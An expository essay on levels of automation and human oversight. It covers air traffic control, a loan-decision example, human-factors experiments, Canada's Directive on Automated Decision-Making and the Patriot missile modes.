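In 2026 the FAA introduced SMART, an AI system for planning traffic. A press release, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, describes a platform that combines 200 data streams and makes recommendations. It forecasts weather and traffic up to months ahead and adjusts schedules to prevent overloads, according to the magazine FLYING, while human controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that SMART covered all 22 of the country's en route centres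 by November, despite earlier concerns in Congress about testing and oversight.

In the four-stage model, SMART highly automates acquisition and analysis and only suggests decisions, which fits the limits from 2000 well. But a plan that reroutes a flight months ahead also determines which aircraft will meet over a given point. The controller who separates two airliners on the day makes a real decision in a situation that the planning software helped create.

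At the Maastricht centre run by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, computer aids can currently only detect conflicts. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that would also show all the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out by itself. Proposing the best solutions is around level 3 or 4, and carrying them out without asking is at least level 7.

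Fewer aircraft fly at night, so a descent is less likely to cause a second conflict, which removes some of the uncertainty. The panel also worried that the pilot may be unable to comply or may get the instruction wrong, and that risk is the same at night. The plan therefore follows the panel's principle of automating more where risk is low, but it uses a looser standard for low risk than the panel did.

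Regulators have combined the stages into a single scale again. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses four levels of AI. At level 0 the AI acquires and analyses information with no link to decision-making, and at level 1 it helps a person to acquire information, analyse it or decide. Level 2 covers automatic decisions or actions under human oversight, and level 3 has little or no human intervention in real time. A single scale is easier to write rules for, but level 1 includes both a display that highlights two aircraft and a program that recommends what to do about them. EASA does say that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

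### Where the stages run together

Parasuraman and colleagues admit that the four stages are a gross simplification. People's perception, analysis, choice and action overlap, and often form a cycle in which actions produce new information. For example, a controller choosing between a descent and a turn might first ask the northbound pilot about the weather below. Asking is an action, but the controller does it to acquire information, and asks because they are already considering a descent.

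The National Research Council panel had also conceded that there is feedback between acquiring information and choosing an action, and kept them apart for convenience. It wrote that its scales were not meant as strict rankings, but its recommendation not to go beyond level 4 requires at least some of the levels to be in order. In practice, the recommendation depends only on the distinction between a computer that suggests an action and one that carries it out, so the exact order of the other levels matters little.

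Jamieson and Skraaning, like Kaber, have more fundamental doubts about information-processing models. An experienced controller may recognise a pattern of traffic and know the usual remedy at once, without a separate step of analysis. If so, a computer that automates "analysis" adds a display that the controller has to fit into an existing way of working, rather than taking over something the controller used to do.

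This is a serious objection to using the model to predict how people will perform, but it matters less for describing the machine. Software does fetch records, compute a number, apply a rule and send a message, usually in separate pieces of code that different teams may have written. One can therefore check what each piece passed on and what it left out.

### A loan, divided into stages

A self-employed plumber asks a bank for a $15,000 loan to replace a van, with repayments of about $480 a month. The bank promises on its website that a human makes every lending decision.

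A program first collects the plumber's bank statements and filters them for income. It recognises a part-time wage of $1,400 a month but ignores transfers from customers, which come at irregular times and average $2,800. Next it divides the repayment by that wage and gets 34%. A loan officer sees this figure, knows that the bank prefers to stay below 30%, and refuses the loan. The program then writes and sends the letter.

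The bank's promise is true. The program suggested nothing, which is level 1, the lowest level on the decision scale. The officer was free to approve the loan and applied a sensible guideline to the figure on the screen. But the acquisition and analysis stages had determined the outcome before the officer opened the file. If all the income had been counted, repayments would have come to 11%, and the same officer would almost certainly have approved the loan.

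Changing one stage at a time can show where a decision is made. If the bank gave the same screen to ten officers, all ten would probably refuse. Replacing them with a rule that refuses anything above 30% would give the same result. Only a change to the filter would make a difference. The officer's judgement would matter a great deal if the figure were 29% and the applicant had just lost a large customer. So "a human makes the decision" can be accurate for borderline cases but misleading for the rest.

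Even the claim that the program suggested nothing depends on where analysis ends. If the screen showed "34%" in red, most officers would take the colour as advice to refuse. If it showed "34%: above guideline", the program would have compared the applicant with a threshold, which is close to choosing an outcome. A bank could call any of these displays "analysis". The overlap between stages, which Parasuraman and colleagues mention as a limitation of their model, is therefore useful to an institution that wants to say a human decides.

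The advice for air traffic control applies only partly to the bank. Showing the ignored transfers in grey, the equivalent of highlighting instead of filtering, would help a lot because an officer could see at a glance that money was coming in every week. Error trapping would help less. If the bank made officers write the reason for each refusal in their own words, this officer would repeat the program's mistake by writing that repayments were too high for the applicant's income.

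The bank also has less reason to trust high automation of the information stages. The recommendation to automate them heavily in air traffic control assumes reliable systems, and a controller can check reliability often, by seeing whether the aircraft turns up where the computer predicted and by talking to the pilot on the radio. The bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and nobody there has any reason to suspect the filter. The plumber would spot the error immediately if the letter gave the monthly income that the program had used, but by then the bank has already refused the loan.

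## Experiments on how the level of automation affects the operator

The 1998 air traffic panel wanted computers only to make suggestions when decisions were risky, partly because it feared controllers would otherwise lose awareness and skill. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested whether automation has these effects by giving people different amounts of it, letting it work properly for a while and then making it fail.

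### Why taking over is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, gives the classic explanation of the out-of-the-loop performance problem, the trouble operators have taking over when automation fails. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, which mostly means watching the automation and stepping in if something goes wrong. Both jobs need abilities that people keep only by controlling the process themselves.

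Operators may lose manual skill after a long period of monitoring. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but a former expert who is out of practice may overshoot and make it swing back and forth, as a beginner does. The operator also has to take over just when the process is misbehaving, so it's hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction.

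Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Monitoring is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm doesn't work. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a 1987 crash at Detroit that killed all but one of the people on board. The crew took off with the flaps and slats set incorrectly, and the warning system they relied on failed to alert them.

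Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 that gradually lost an engine over the Pacific. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust, so the crew did not realise how serious the problem was until the autopilot no longer did so. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or at least practise on a simulator, and that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants depended on people who had learned their skills under manual control. If so, a plant could seem safe for years and become riskier as those people retired.

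These arguments explain why automation might cause trouble but not how much automation it takes.

### Endsley's experiments

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to a decision. When the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. People lost less awareness when they had more control over the decision. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking, since someone who works out an answer tends to understand the situation better than someone who only checks a computer's answer. Their results supported intermediate levels of automation.

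Kaber and Endsley describe a new ten-level scale that divides a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. At each level, the human, the computer or both do each part. In their experiment, thirty university students tried these levels on a simple computer task in which coloured boxes of different sizes moved toward the centre of a screen at different speeds. The students earned points by eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. They could not eliminate them all, so they needed a strategy.

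Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work manually for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked questions about it, a standard way of measuring situation awareness.

Five of the ten levels show how mixed the results were:

| Level | Generates options | Selects | Carries out | Notable result |
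|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Most boxes missed |
| 2. Action support | Human | Human | Both | Among the most boxes handled |
| 3. Batch processing | Human | Human | Computer | Among the most boxes handled, but poor recovery from failures |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Among the fewest boxes missed, but poor recovery from failures |
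| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Among the best for understanding priorities and progress |

Students did about equally well at levels 2 and 3 while the automation worked, but they recovered worse from failures at level 3, where they lined up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think this kept the students' attention on future boxes, so they overlooked what was happening at the moment.

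Students understood the state of the task better when the computer made or shared the selection, even under full automation. This contradicts the idea that more automation means less awareness. The students may have understood more because they had less to do and more time to look at the screen. But they had no second task, and an employer who automates a job will usually give the operator other work, which could remove this advantage.

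*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports the full results. People benefited most when the computer helped to carry out actions, but only while the automation was working. Performance was worse when people and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Sharing a step is therefore not necessarily a safe compromise, even if a scale places it halfway between human and machine.

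### Combining 18 experiments

A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. "Degree of automation" combines levels and stages into a single ranking. A system ranks higher if it has a higher level at the same stage, or if it also automates later stages. An aid that diagnoses a fault and recommends a repair therefore ranks above one that only diagnoses it. The rule cannot rank a high level at an early stage against a low level at a late stage, but none of the 18 experiments compared such a pair.

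Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and, separately, by each result. Two conditions tied on a result unless the difference between them was statistically significant. The researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from +1, when every increase in automation goes with a better result, to −1, when every increase goes with a worse one.

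*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports one of the 18 experiments. In it, 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. One group worked manually, and the others had one of three aids. The first aid diagnosed faults, the second also recommended what to do, and the third also carried out its recommendation if the student confirmed it. Students had trouble returning to manual work only after using the third aid.

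Three aids make three pairs. The first two aids tie, and the third is worse than each of them. If $C$ is the number of pairs in which more automation went with a better result, $D$ the number in which it went with a worse one, $T$ the number of ties and $P$ the number of pairs, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{P(P-T)}} = \frac{0-2}{\sqrt{3 \times 2}} \approx -0.82$$

This matches the value that the meta-analysis gives for the experiment. The overall figures are averages of such values:

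| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Experiments in the same direction as the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 5 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 |

With more automation, people did better and felt less busy while the automation worked, but they did worse when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the "lumberjack effect", because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) Three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis also wrote this paper.

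The evidence for automation's benefit is stronger than the evidence for its harm. Twelve of 16 experiments found better routine performance, but fewer than half of those that measured situation awareness found a loss. Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the computer selected options, which is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis's coding of their experiment, where workload rises strongly with automation (+0.80).

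Tau gives the direction of an effect but not its size. Performance increases of 1% and 50% both count as +1 if they are statistically significant. A designer needs to know the size, and how often the automation will fail. Suppose a more automated aid saves a plant $100 on every ordinary run but adds $50,000 to the cost of a failure. The aid is worth having if it fails less than about once in 500 runs. Neither the −0.34 nor the +0.51 helps with that calculation, so a lumberjack effect is not by itself a reason to choose less automation.

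### The boundary between analysis and action

Six of the 18 experiments compared aids that only helped to analyse information with aids that also helped to select an action. The pattern was much stronger in these six, with an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable when automation goes from analysing information to selecting actions. They suggested that choosing an action yourself helps you remember and understand the situation.

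The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. It seems to come from only two of the six experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1, and the same three researchers ran both. In one of them, the life-support experiment, students who had received recommendations performed as well after returning to manual work as students who had received only a diagnosis. Students did worse when the computer had also carried out the plan. That experiment therefore supports keeping people involved in the action, but with the boundary one stage later.

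An experiment with pilots fits the proposed boundary better, although it concerns wrong advice rather than a loss of automation. Manzey and colleagues describe how commercial pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft using either an aid that located the ice or one that also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong. The aid that recommended a response did more harm, and pilots followed its recommendations even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted them.

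*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) also supports leaving the last step to a person. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target and they controlled the weapon's release than when the computer did everything. The experiment found this advantage during normal operation, so it doesn't show that the pilots would have coped better with a failure.

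Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a life-support simulation that had a contrary result. One aid recommended actions, and another carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People with the veto did better when the automation later failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But only the veto had a time limit, which may have made them more attentive. In the benefits office, a 24-hour veto window might likewise make an official check a single refusal more carefully, but it probably wouldn't have that effect if the official had 300 refusals to check.

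### Students and nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the meta-analysis mostly describes students who had learned a task in a few hours. Only four of the 18 experiments tested other participants. Two used military personnel, one group with no expertise in the task and the other with some. The remaining two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

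The lumberjack pattern is hard to see in these four experiments. Greater automation improved routine performance in the experiment with pilots, made no difference in two others and worsened it in the fourth. Only the experiment with controllers measured manual performance after a failure, and the degree of automation had no effect on it.

The two military experiments were very small, however. One had six participants and the other had three at each level of automation, so they could easily have missed a real effect. The table that Jamieson and Skraaning use is also incomplete, because it gives the pilots +1 for routine performance but no score for failures. The pilots did worse with the more automated aid when its advice was wrong, so trained professionals are susceptible to the problem too.

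Jamieson and Skraaning had their own evidence from experiments going back to 1997, which they listed in their 2018 talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*. They ran the most direct test, published as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and behaviour of a whole nuclear plant.

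Eight crews of licensed operators used a computerised system that guided them through tests of the plant's pressure relief system. Each crew worked with four versions, from manual to highly automated, and in each scenario a valve failed to close. The crews handled the fault about equally well with every version, and their situation awareness scores rose with the level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

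Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The valve failed, but the automation that guided the crews kept working.
- The awareness test asked which measurements were important, not what their current values were.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with greater automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
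- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The first objection matters most. A system that helps crews follow a procedure may well help them deal with a broken valve, and the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when that help disappears or is wrong. But the experiment is relevant to designers, because many dangerous faults begin outside the automation. In the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, a faulty sensor triggered software that then worked as designed. Jamieson and Skraaning tested a realistic kind of fault, though not the kind in most of the 18 experiments.

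The objection about awareness is also convincing. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators' own reports are harder to interpret, because the operators may have noticed a real risk that did not affect their performance in these scenarios, or they may just have disliked having less to do.

The experiment had only eight crews. If seven of them had done worse with the most automated version than with the manual one, the result would still have missed the usual 5% threshold on a simple sign test, which counts only how many crews did better or worse. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. Jamieson and Skraaning could use more sensitive methods, and eight crews were enough to reveal differences in the awareness scores and the operators' reports. Their result is decent evidence against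 a very large effect on how crews handle such faults, but not against a moderate one.

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues also went beyond simple laboratory tasks and found results that favour automation. Workload fell as the level of automation rose, even during disruptions, and performance varied least from person to person at the highest level. They add that a middle level may provide much of the benefit more cheaply.

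Wickens and colleagues can claim reasonable support for the lumberjack pattern among students doing fairly simple tasks. They can also cite accident reports as evidence that professionals lose track of automated systems. Those reports can't show that higher levels of automation cause more of these accidents, though, because they leave out the flights on which the automation helped. Jamieson and Skraaning can claim that nobody has shown the pattern to hold generally for trained crews in complex workplaces, so a designer should not treat it as a law. They have not shown that it is absent there, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open.

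The experiments on both sides also share the weakness that failures came too often to be surprising. The students in Endsley and Kaber's experiment faced three failures in ten minutes. The nuclear crews met a stuck valve in every scenario and had probably begun to expect one by the second scenario. People tend to be worse at detecting an automated system's first failure than later ones, and an operator at a reliable plant may work for years before seeing one. These experiments could therefore underestimate the harm that Bainbridge described, especially the loss of skill, which takes longer to appear than an afternoon in a laboratory.

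## Choosing a level: aborted take-offs and Canada's impact levels

Many airline pilots never have an engine fail during take-off in their whole career. When it does happen, the pilot is likely to be surprised and has only seconds to respond. Before each take-off, the crew works out a speed called V1. Below V1 there is enough runway left to stop, but above it the pilot should continue, even on one engine, because braking might not stop the aircraft before the runway ends.

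Say V1 is 140 knots and an engine fails at 136. On the remaining engine the aircraft gains about 2 knots a second, so it reaches V1 two seconds later. A pilot who needs three seconds to recognise the failure, decide to abort and begin to brake will start braking at 142 knots. With ordinary hard braking, the aircraft stops about 100 metres further along the runway than if the pilot had started braking at V1. On a runway with no length to spare, aborting was right when the engine failed but wrong by the time the pilot acted.

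Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, argues in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005) that the division of work between people and machines should change with the situation. Inagaki had earlier applied this idea to take-offs, and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide whether to abort. At 80 knots the pilot has time to check whether an engine warning is genuine, for example by looking at the instruments or feeling whether the aircraft pulls to one side. Close to V1, the same check can turn a safe abort into an overrun, so authority should pass to the computer as the time left shrinks.

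This conflicts with many aviation researchers' principle that the human must remain the final authority over the automation. The principle has a good rationale, since a pilot may have information that the computer lacks, but a pilot with two seconds left can hardly use it. A more practical worry is that the pilot has to know who is in charge. This is clear if authority passes at a speed the crew agreed on beforehand, but if the computer calculates the moment itself, the pilot could lose a critical second wondering whether it has taken over.

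A milder option is for the computer to recommend a decision but leave the pilot to make it. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which a display showing "Go" or "Abort" after an engine failure worked better than a conventional one. Such a recommendation is level 4 on the ten-level scale. It saves the pilot some thinking time but not the time needed to react. If it cut the pilot's response time from three seconds to two, the pilot would respond just in time after a failure at 136 knots but too late after one at 138.

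### Risk, urgency and rescue

Parasuraman and colleagues offer more general rules for choosing a level. In their four-stage model, the designer first asks how a proposed level would affect the people who work with it, including their workload, awareness and skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of wrong decisions would be.

They define risk as the probability of an error multiplied by its cost. High automation of decisions suits low-risk functions and very urgent ones, where a person has no time to respond. They accept it for high-risk functions only if no human is expected to step in when the automation fails.

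That last condition matters because people who have watched reliable automation for years tend to be poor at stepping in when it fails, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. A human backup may therefore add less safety than it seems to. If a design depends on a person stepping in, the designer should keep that person active in the decision. Otherwise the system has to be safe without them. A lift, for example, has mechanical clamps that grip the rails if it falls, so its passengers don't need to operate a brake.

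A company could easily abuse the condition, though, by deleting the backup role from the manual, which would meet it on paper without making anything safer. When no one can correct the machine's errors, safety depends entirely on how often it is wrong. This is true of an automatic abort at 138 knots, because the pilot could not sensibly undo it once the brakes are on.

### Comparing the human with the machine

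*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. It compares the expected value of each choice, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The comparison requires the error rates of the person and the machine, the benefits and harms of right and wrong responses, and the probability of a failure.

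One way to write it uses these symbols:

- $p$ is the probability that a failure occurs.
- $m_H$ and $m_A$ are the probabilities that the human and the automation miss a real failure.
- $f_H$ and $f_A$ are the probabilities that each raises a false alarm when nothing has failed.
- $C_M$ is how much worse it is to miss a failure than to respond to it correctly.
- $C_F$ is how much worse a false alarm is than correctly doing nothing.

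The expected loss from either candidate is $p\,m\,C_M + (1-p)\,f\,C_F$, using that candidate's own $m$ and $f$. The automation is the better choice if its loss is smaller, which rearranges to

$$p\,C_M\,(m_H - m_A) > (1-p)\,C_F\,(f_A - f_H)$$

The left side is what the automation saves by missing fewer failures. The right side is what it costs by raising more false alarms.

Here are some invented numbers for the last few knots before V1. An engine fails in this range on 1 take-off in 100,000. The pilot fails to abort in time in 20% of those cases and the automation in 2%. A missed failure costs $5 million on average and a needless abort $100,000. By missing fewer failures, the automation saves an average of $9 per take-off, so it is worth having only if it adds fewer than about one needless abort in 11,000 take-offs. A system that added one in 5,000 would do very well in a test of real engine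 failures, but it would cause 20 extra needless aborts for every real failure, which would cost $20 per take-off.

At 80 knots the pilot has time to think and might miss only 1% of failures. The left side is then negative, so the pilot should decide unless the automation raises fewer false alarms. This reproduces Inagaki's conclusion, mostly by changing $m_H$. A needless abort is also more dangerous at high speed, which strengthens the case against the automation just as the pilot is running out of time. Whether this danger outweighs the pilot's higher miss rate depends on the figures.

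### When approval is worth its cost

Sheridan and Parasuraman note that the same method can compare different kinds of automation, so it can help designers choose between requiring human approval and letting a program act without review.

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year by computer, and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. A reviewer costs $20 a case and catches 60% of the errors. Each error that gets through costs $5,000, or $1,000 if people can correct it later.

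| | Error costs $5,000 | Error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval: paying the reviewers | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Approval: the 40 errors they miss | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| **Approval, total** | **$400,000** | **$240,000** |
| **No review, total (100 errors)** | **$500,000** | **$100,000** |

Requiring approval is cheaper than having no review when errors are expensive, but not when people can mostly correct them later. Reviewing a case costs $20 and prevents an average loss of $30 (1% × 60% × $5,000). If people can mostly correct the error later, review prevents an average loss of only $6. The two options cost the same when an error costs about $3,300.

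These totals depend on several assumptions, and fairly small changes to them reverse the answer.

The $100,000 figure depends on every error coming to light without a search. If only 30% do, and the rest still cost $5,000 each, the average error costs $3,800. Approval is then cheaper again, at $352,000 against $380,000. The agency could have the same reviewers check every case afterwards, but they would still cost $200,000 and miss 40 errors, bringing the total to $460,000. That is more than the same review would cost beforehand. Later review saves money mainly when it can use a sample, or when the people affected complain.

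The example also assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct decision. If they wrongly overturned 20 of the 9,900 correct decisions, or about one in 500, the new errors at $5,000 each would wipe out the $100,000 advantage of approval in the first column. That advantage is $10 a case, so approval also stops being worthwhile if waiting for the reviewer costs the average applicant more than $10.

The EDPS warns that adding a human to the process does not by itself ensure better outcomes, and here the result depends on the 60% catch rate. If the reviewers catch fewer than 40% of errors, the agency does better without them, even at $5,000 an error. The catch rate probably also depends on the machine's error rate, since people who see one mistake in a thousand cases tend to check less carefully than people who see one in ten.

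A third option, between reviewing every case and reviewing none, is to review only the cases most likely to contain errors. If the program could pick out a fifth of the cases that contained four-fifths of the errors, reviewing those would cost $40,000 and catch 48 errors. The total would be $300,000, less than either option in the first column. But the program would then determine which cases a human sees, and somebody would have to check that it sorts them correctly.

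### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government has made reversibility part of a binding rule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts automated systems into four levels according to the likely impact of the decision. In its April 2023 text, the main differences are these:

| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Must a human make the final decision? | Who must approve the system itself? |
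|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | No | No special approval |
| II | Moderate | Probably reversible and short-term | No | No special approval |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Yes | The institution's deputy head |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | Yes | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The boundary between levels II and III matches the worked example. The program may act alone where an agency can undo the effects, since an error is then less serious, but a person must approve the decision first where it can't. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes the requirement for a final human decision in these terms, and suggests that the directive may extend to AI agents that delegate tasks or carry out transactions. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed risk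 framework for Canadian organisations.

At levels III and IV the directive also requires "specific human intervention points" during the process, as well as a human decision at the end. These points matter in cases like the plumber's loan, where the officer made the decision after a filter had discarded most of the applicant's income. A person who checked the income figures would have caught the error. But the directive does not specify where the intervention points should be, so an institution could put them somewhere less useful.

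The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers any system that makes or supports a decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision. A federal lender that used the plumber's program would have to assess it, although the program only calculated a percentage.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, went further on what people should do. At levels III and IV, they would review the system's output "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override it. At levels I and II, they would take part in quality assurance and be able to override decisions. Departments would have to record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects and use them to correct problems. Those records would supply some of the numbers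 invented for the worked example, because overrides show errors that reviewers caught and complaints show some they missed.

The directive and the take-off case seem to give opposite advice. Aborting a take-off at high speed is among the most irreversible and consequential decisions, so by Canada's logic a human should make it, but Inagaki would give it to the computer. The cases differ in whether the decision can wait. A permit application can normally wait a day without harm. The rule for levels III and IV assumes such a delay is harmless and has no exception for urgent cases, such as an emergency payment to someone who can't buy food.

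### How a system gets its level

A department finds the impact level by filling in a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce risk, worth up to 77. A risk score of up to 25% of the maximum is level I, up to 50% is level II, up to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

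The impact questions cover reversibility along with rights, health, economic interests and duration, and carry 52 points. Questions about the data carry 55, and the rest concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. A system that scored the maximum on impact and nothing elsewhere would reach 31%, which is level II, where a human does not have to make the final decision. This case is extreme, because a system with such serious effects would almost certainly also score points for handling personal data. But it would need about 35 more points from other areas to reach level III, so severe consequences alone can never trigger the requirement for a human to make the final decision.

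Good risk management can also lower the level. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation may deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system with 95 risk points, or 56%, is at level III, but the deduction reduces its score to about 81 points, or 48%, which is level II. This makes some sense because the mitigation questions cover audit trails and ways to challenge a decision, which make errors easier to find and correct. But they also cover privacy and consultations, and consulting widely does not make a decision such as an eviction easier to reverse.

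It is harder to defend the instruction that a department should choose the lowest-scoring option when it does not know the answer to a question. A department that knows little about its system could end up with a lower level and less human involvement than one that has studied the risks. The tool requires a second assessment before launch, when the department should know more, but a cautious rule would give unknown answers the highest score and lower it only if the department finds an answer that justifies it.

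Unknown error rates cause the same difficulty for the expected-value method. In the first column of the worked example, approval is cheaper only if the program is wrong in more than 0.67% of cases. An agency that found ten errors in 1,000 randomly chosen decisions would estimate an error rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Because 0.67% falls within that range, the sample doesn't establish whether approval is cheaper. The range is also valid only if the checkers spotted every error in the sample.

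### Severity and probability in Singapore

The Singapore framework that defines "in", "on" and "out of" the loop offers companies a simpler guide, a matrix that rates the severity and the probability of harm from a wrong decision as high or low. A company uses the box its case falls into to judge how much human involvement it needs. Unlike the Canadian directive, which binds federal institutions, the framework is voluntary, and companies work out for themselves what counts as harm and how likely it is.

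The matrix separates the probability of a loss from its size, whereas an expected value combines them. A one-in-ten chance of losing $50 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million both come to $5 on average, but the matrix puts them in opposite corners, as most people would. Its simplicity also makes it less precise. With only "high" and "low" to choose from, a company can't distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and the choice in the worked example depends on that difference.

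Keeping severity separate is especially useful when a few errors are far worse than the rest. If 99 of the agency's 100 errors cost $1,000 each and the last one costs $401,000, the average is still $5,000, so the expected totals stay at $400,000 for approval and $500,000 for no review. But under approval the agency would pay about $240,000 if the reviewer caught the big error and about $640,000 if not. Catching that one error matters more than catching all the others together, and a uniform $20 check is a poor way to do it. The agency would do better to work out which kinds of case could end in disaster and spend much more on checking those.

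The agency may not know that such cases exist. An error that happens once in 10,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 1,000. The agency would then estimate from past data that errors cost $1,000 each and conclude that it doesn't need reviewers.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One well-known alternative, minimax, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here it favours no review, because the worst outcome costs $500,000 without review and $640,000 with it. The reviewers must be paid and might still miss the one error that matters. A cautious rule therefore doesn't always lead to more human involvement.

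### Harms without a price

All of these calculations put a dollar figure on an error, but for some harms no figure is convincing. An agency can estimate the bank charges caused by a late payment, but it has no comparable way to price a family's eviction or a refugee's deportation to a country where they are in danger. If the agency gives such a harm any finite price, a large enough saving on reviewers will outweigh it.

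Canada's questionnaire uses points instead of dollars, but adding them up still trades different concerns against each other, though less visibly. A point for the effect on someone's rights counts exactly as much as a point for how the department collects its data. The alternative is a flat rule that a person must make certain decisions whatever the cost, such as any decision that removes someone from their home. Such a rule is crude and can waste money if the reviewers catch nothing, but nobody has to estimate an error rate before it applies.

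The calculation also depends on whose costs it counts. In the worked example, the agency pays the reviewers' $200,000, while the people it wrongly refuses bear most of the cost of the errors. An agency that looked only at its own budget would compare $200,000 with almost nothing and drop the reviewers, even when human approval was better overall. A binding rule prevents this at levels III and IV, but the department that wants the system also answers the questionnaire that determines its level.

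## The Patriot missile system and the three loop phrases

The crew of an air defence battery may have very little time to make an irreversible decision. The US Army's Patriot system, in service since the early 1980s, has one mode in which the crew must approve a launch and another in which the computer launches unless the crew stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

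### Semi-automatic and automatic

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies each one by its flight path and other characteristics. The operators see the classification as a symbol on a screen. The battery also sends out a coded radio query, called "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Once launched, each interceptor follows the target using its own guidance system, according to MIT Technology Review.

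John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how the two modes divide the work:

| Function | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the object | The computer classifies it, and operators add outside information | The same |
| Launching | Nothing fires until an operator authorises it | The system fires unless an operator halts it |
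| Reaching the target | The missile steers itself, and an operator can abort it in flight | The same |

Switching to automatic mode changes only the launch, which the operator no longer has to approve but can still veto. This is one step on the ten-level scale, from level 5 to level 6, but Hawley considers the two modes so different that moving between them is a break in the system's evolution. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes an operator who switches to automatic as trading control to the computer.

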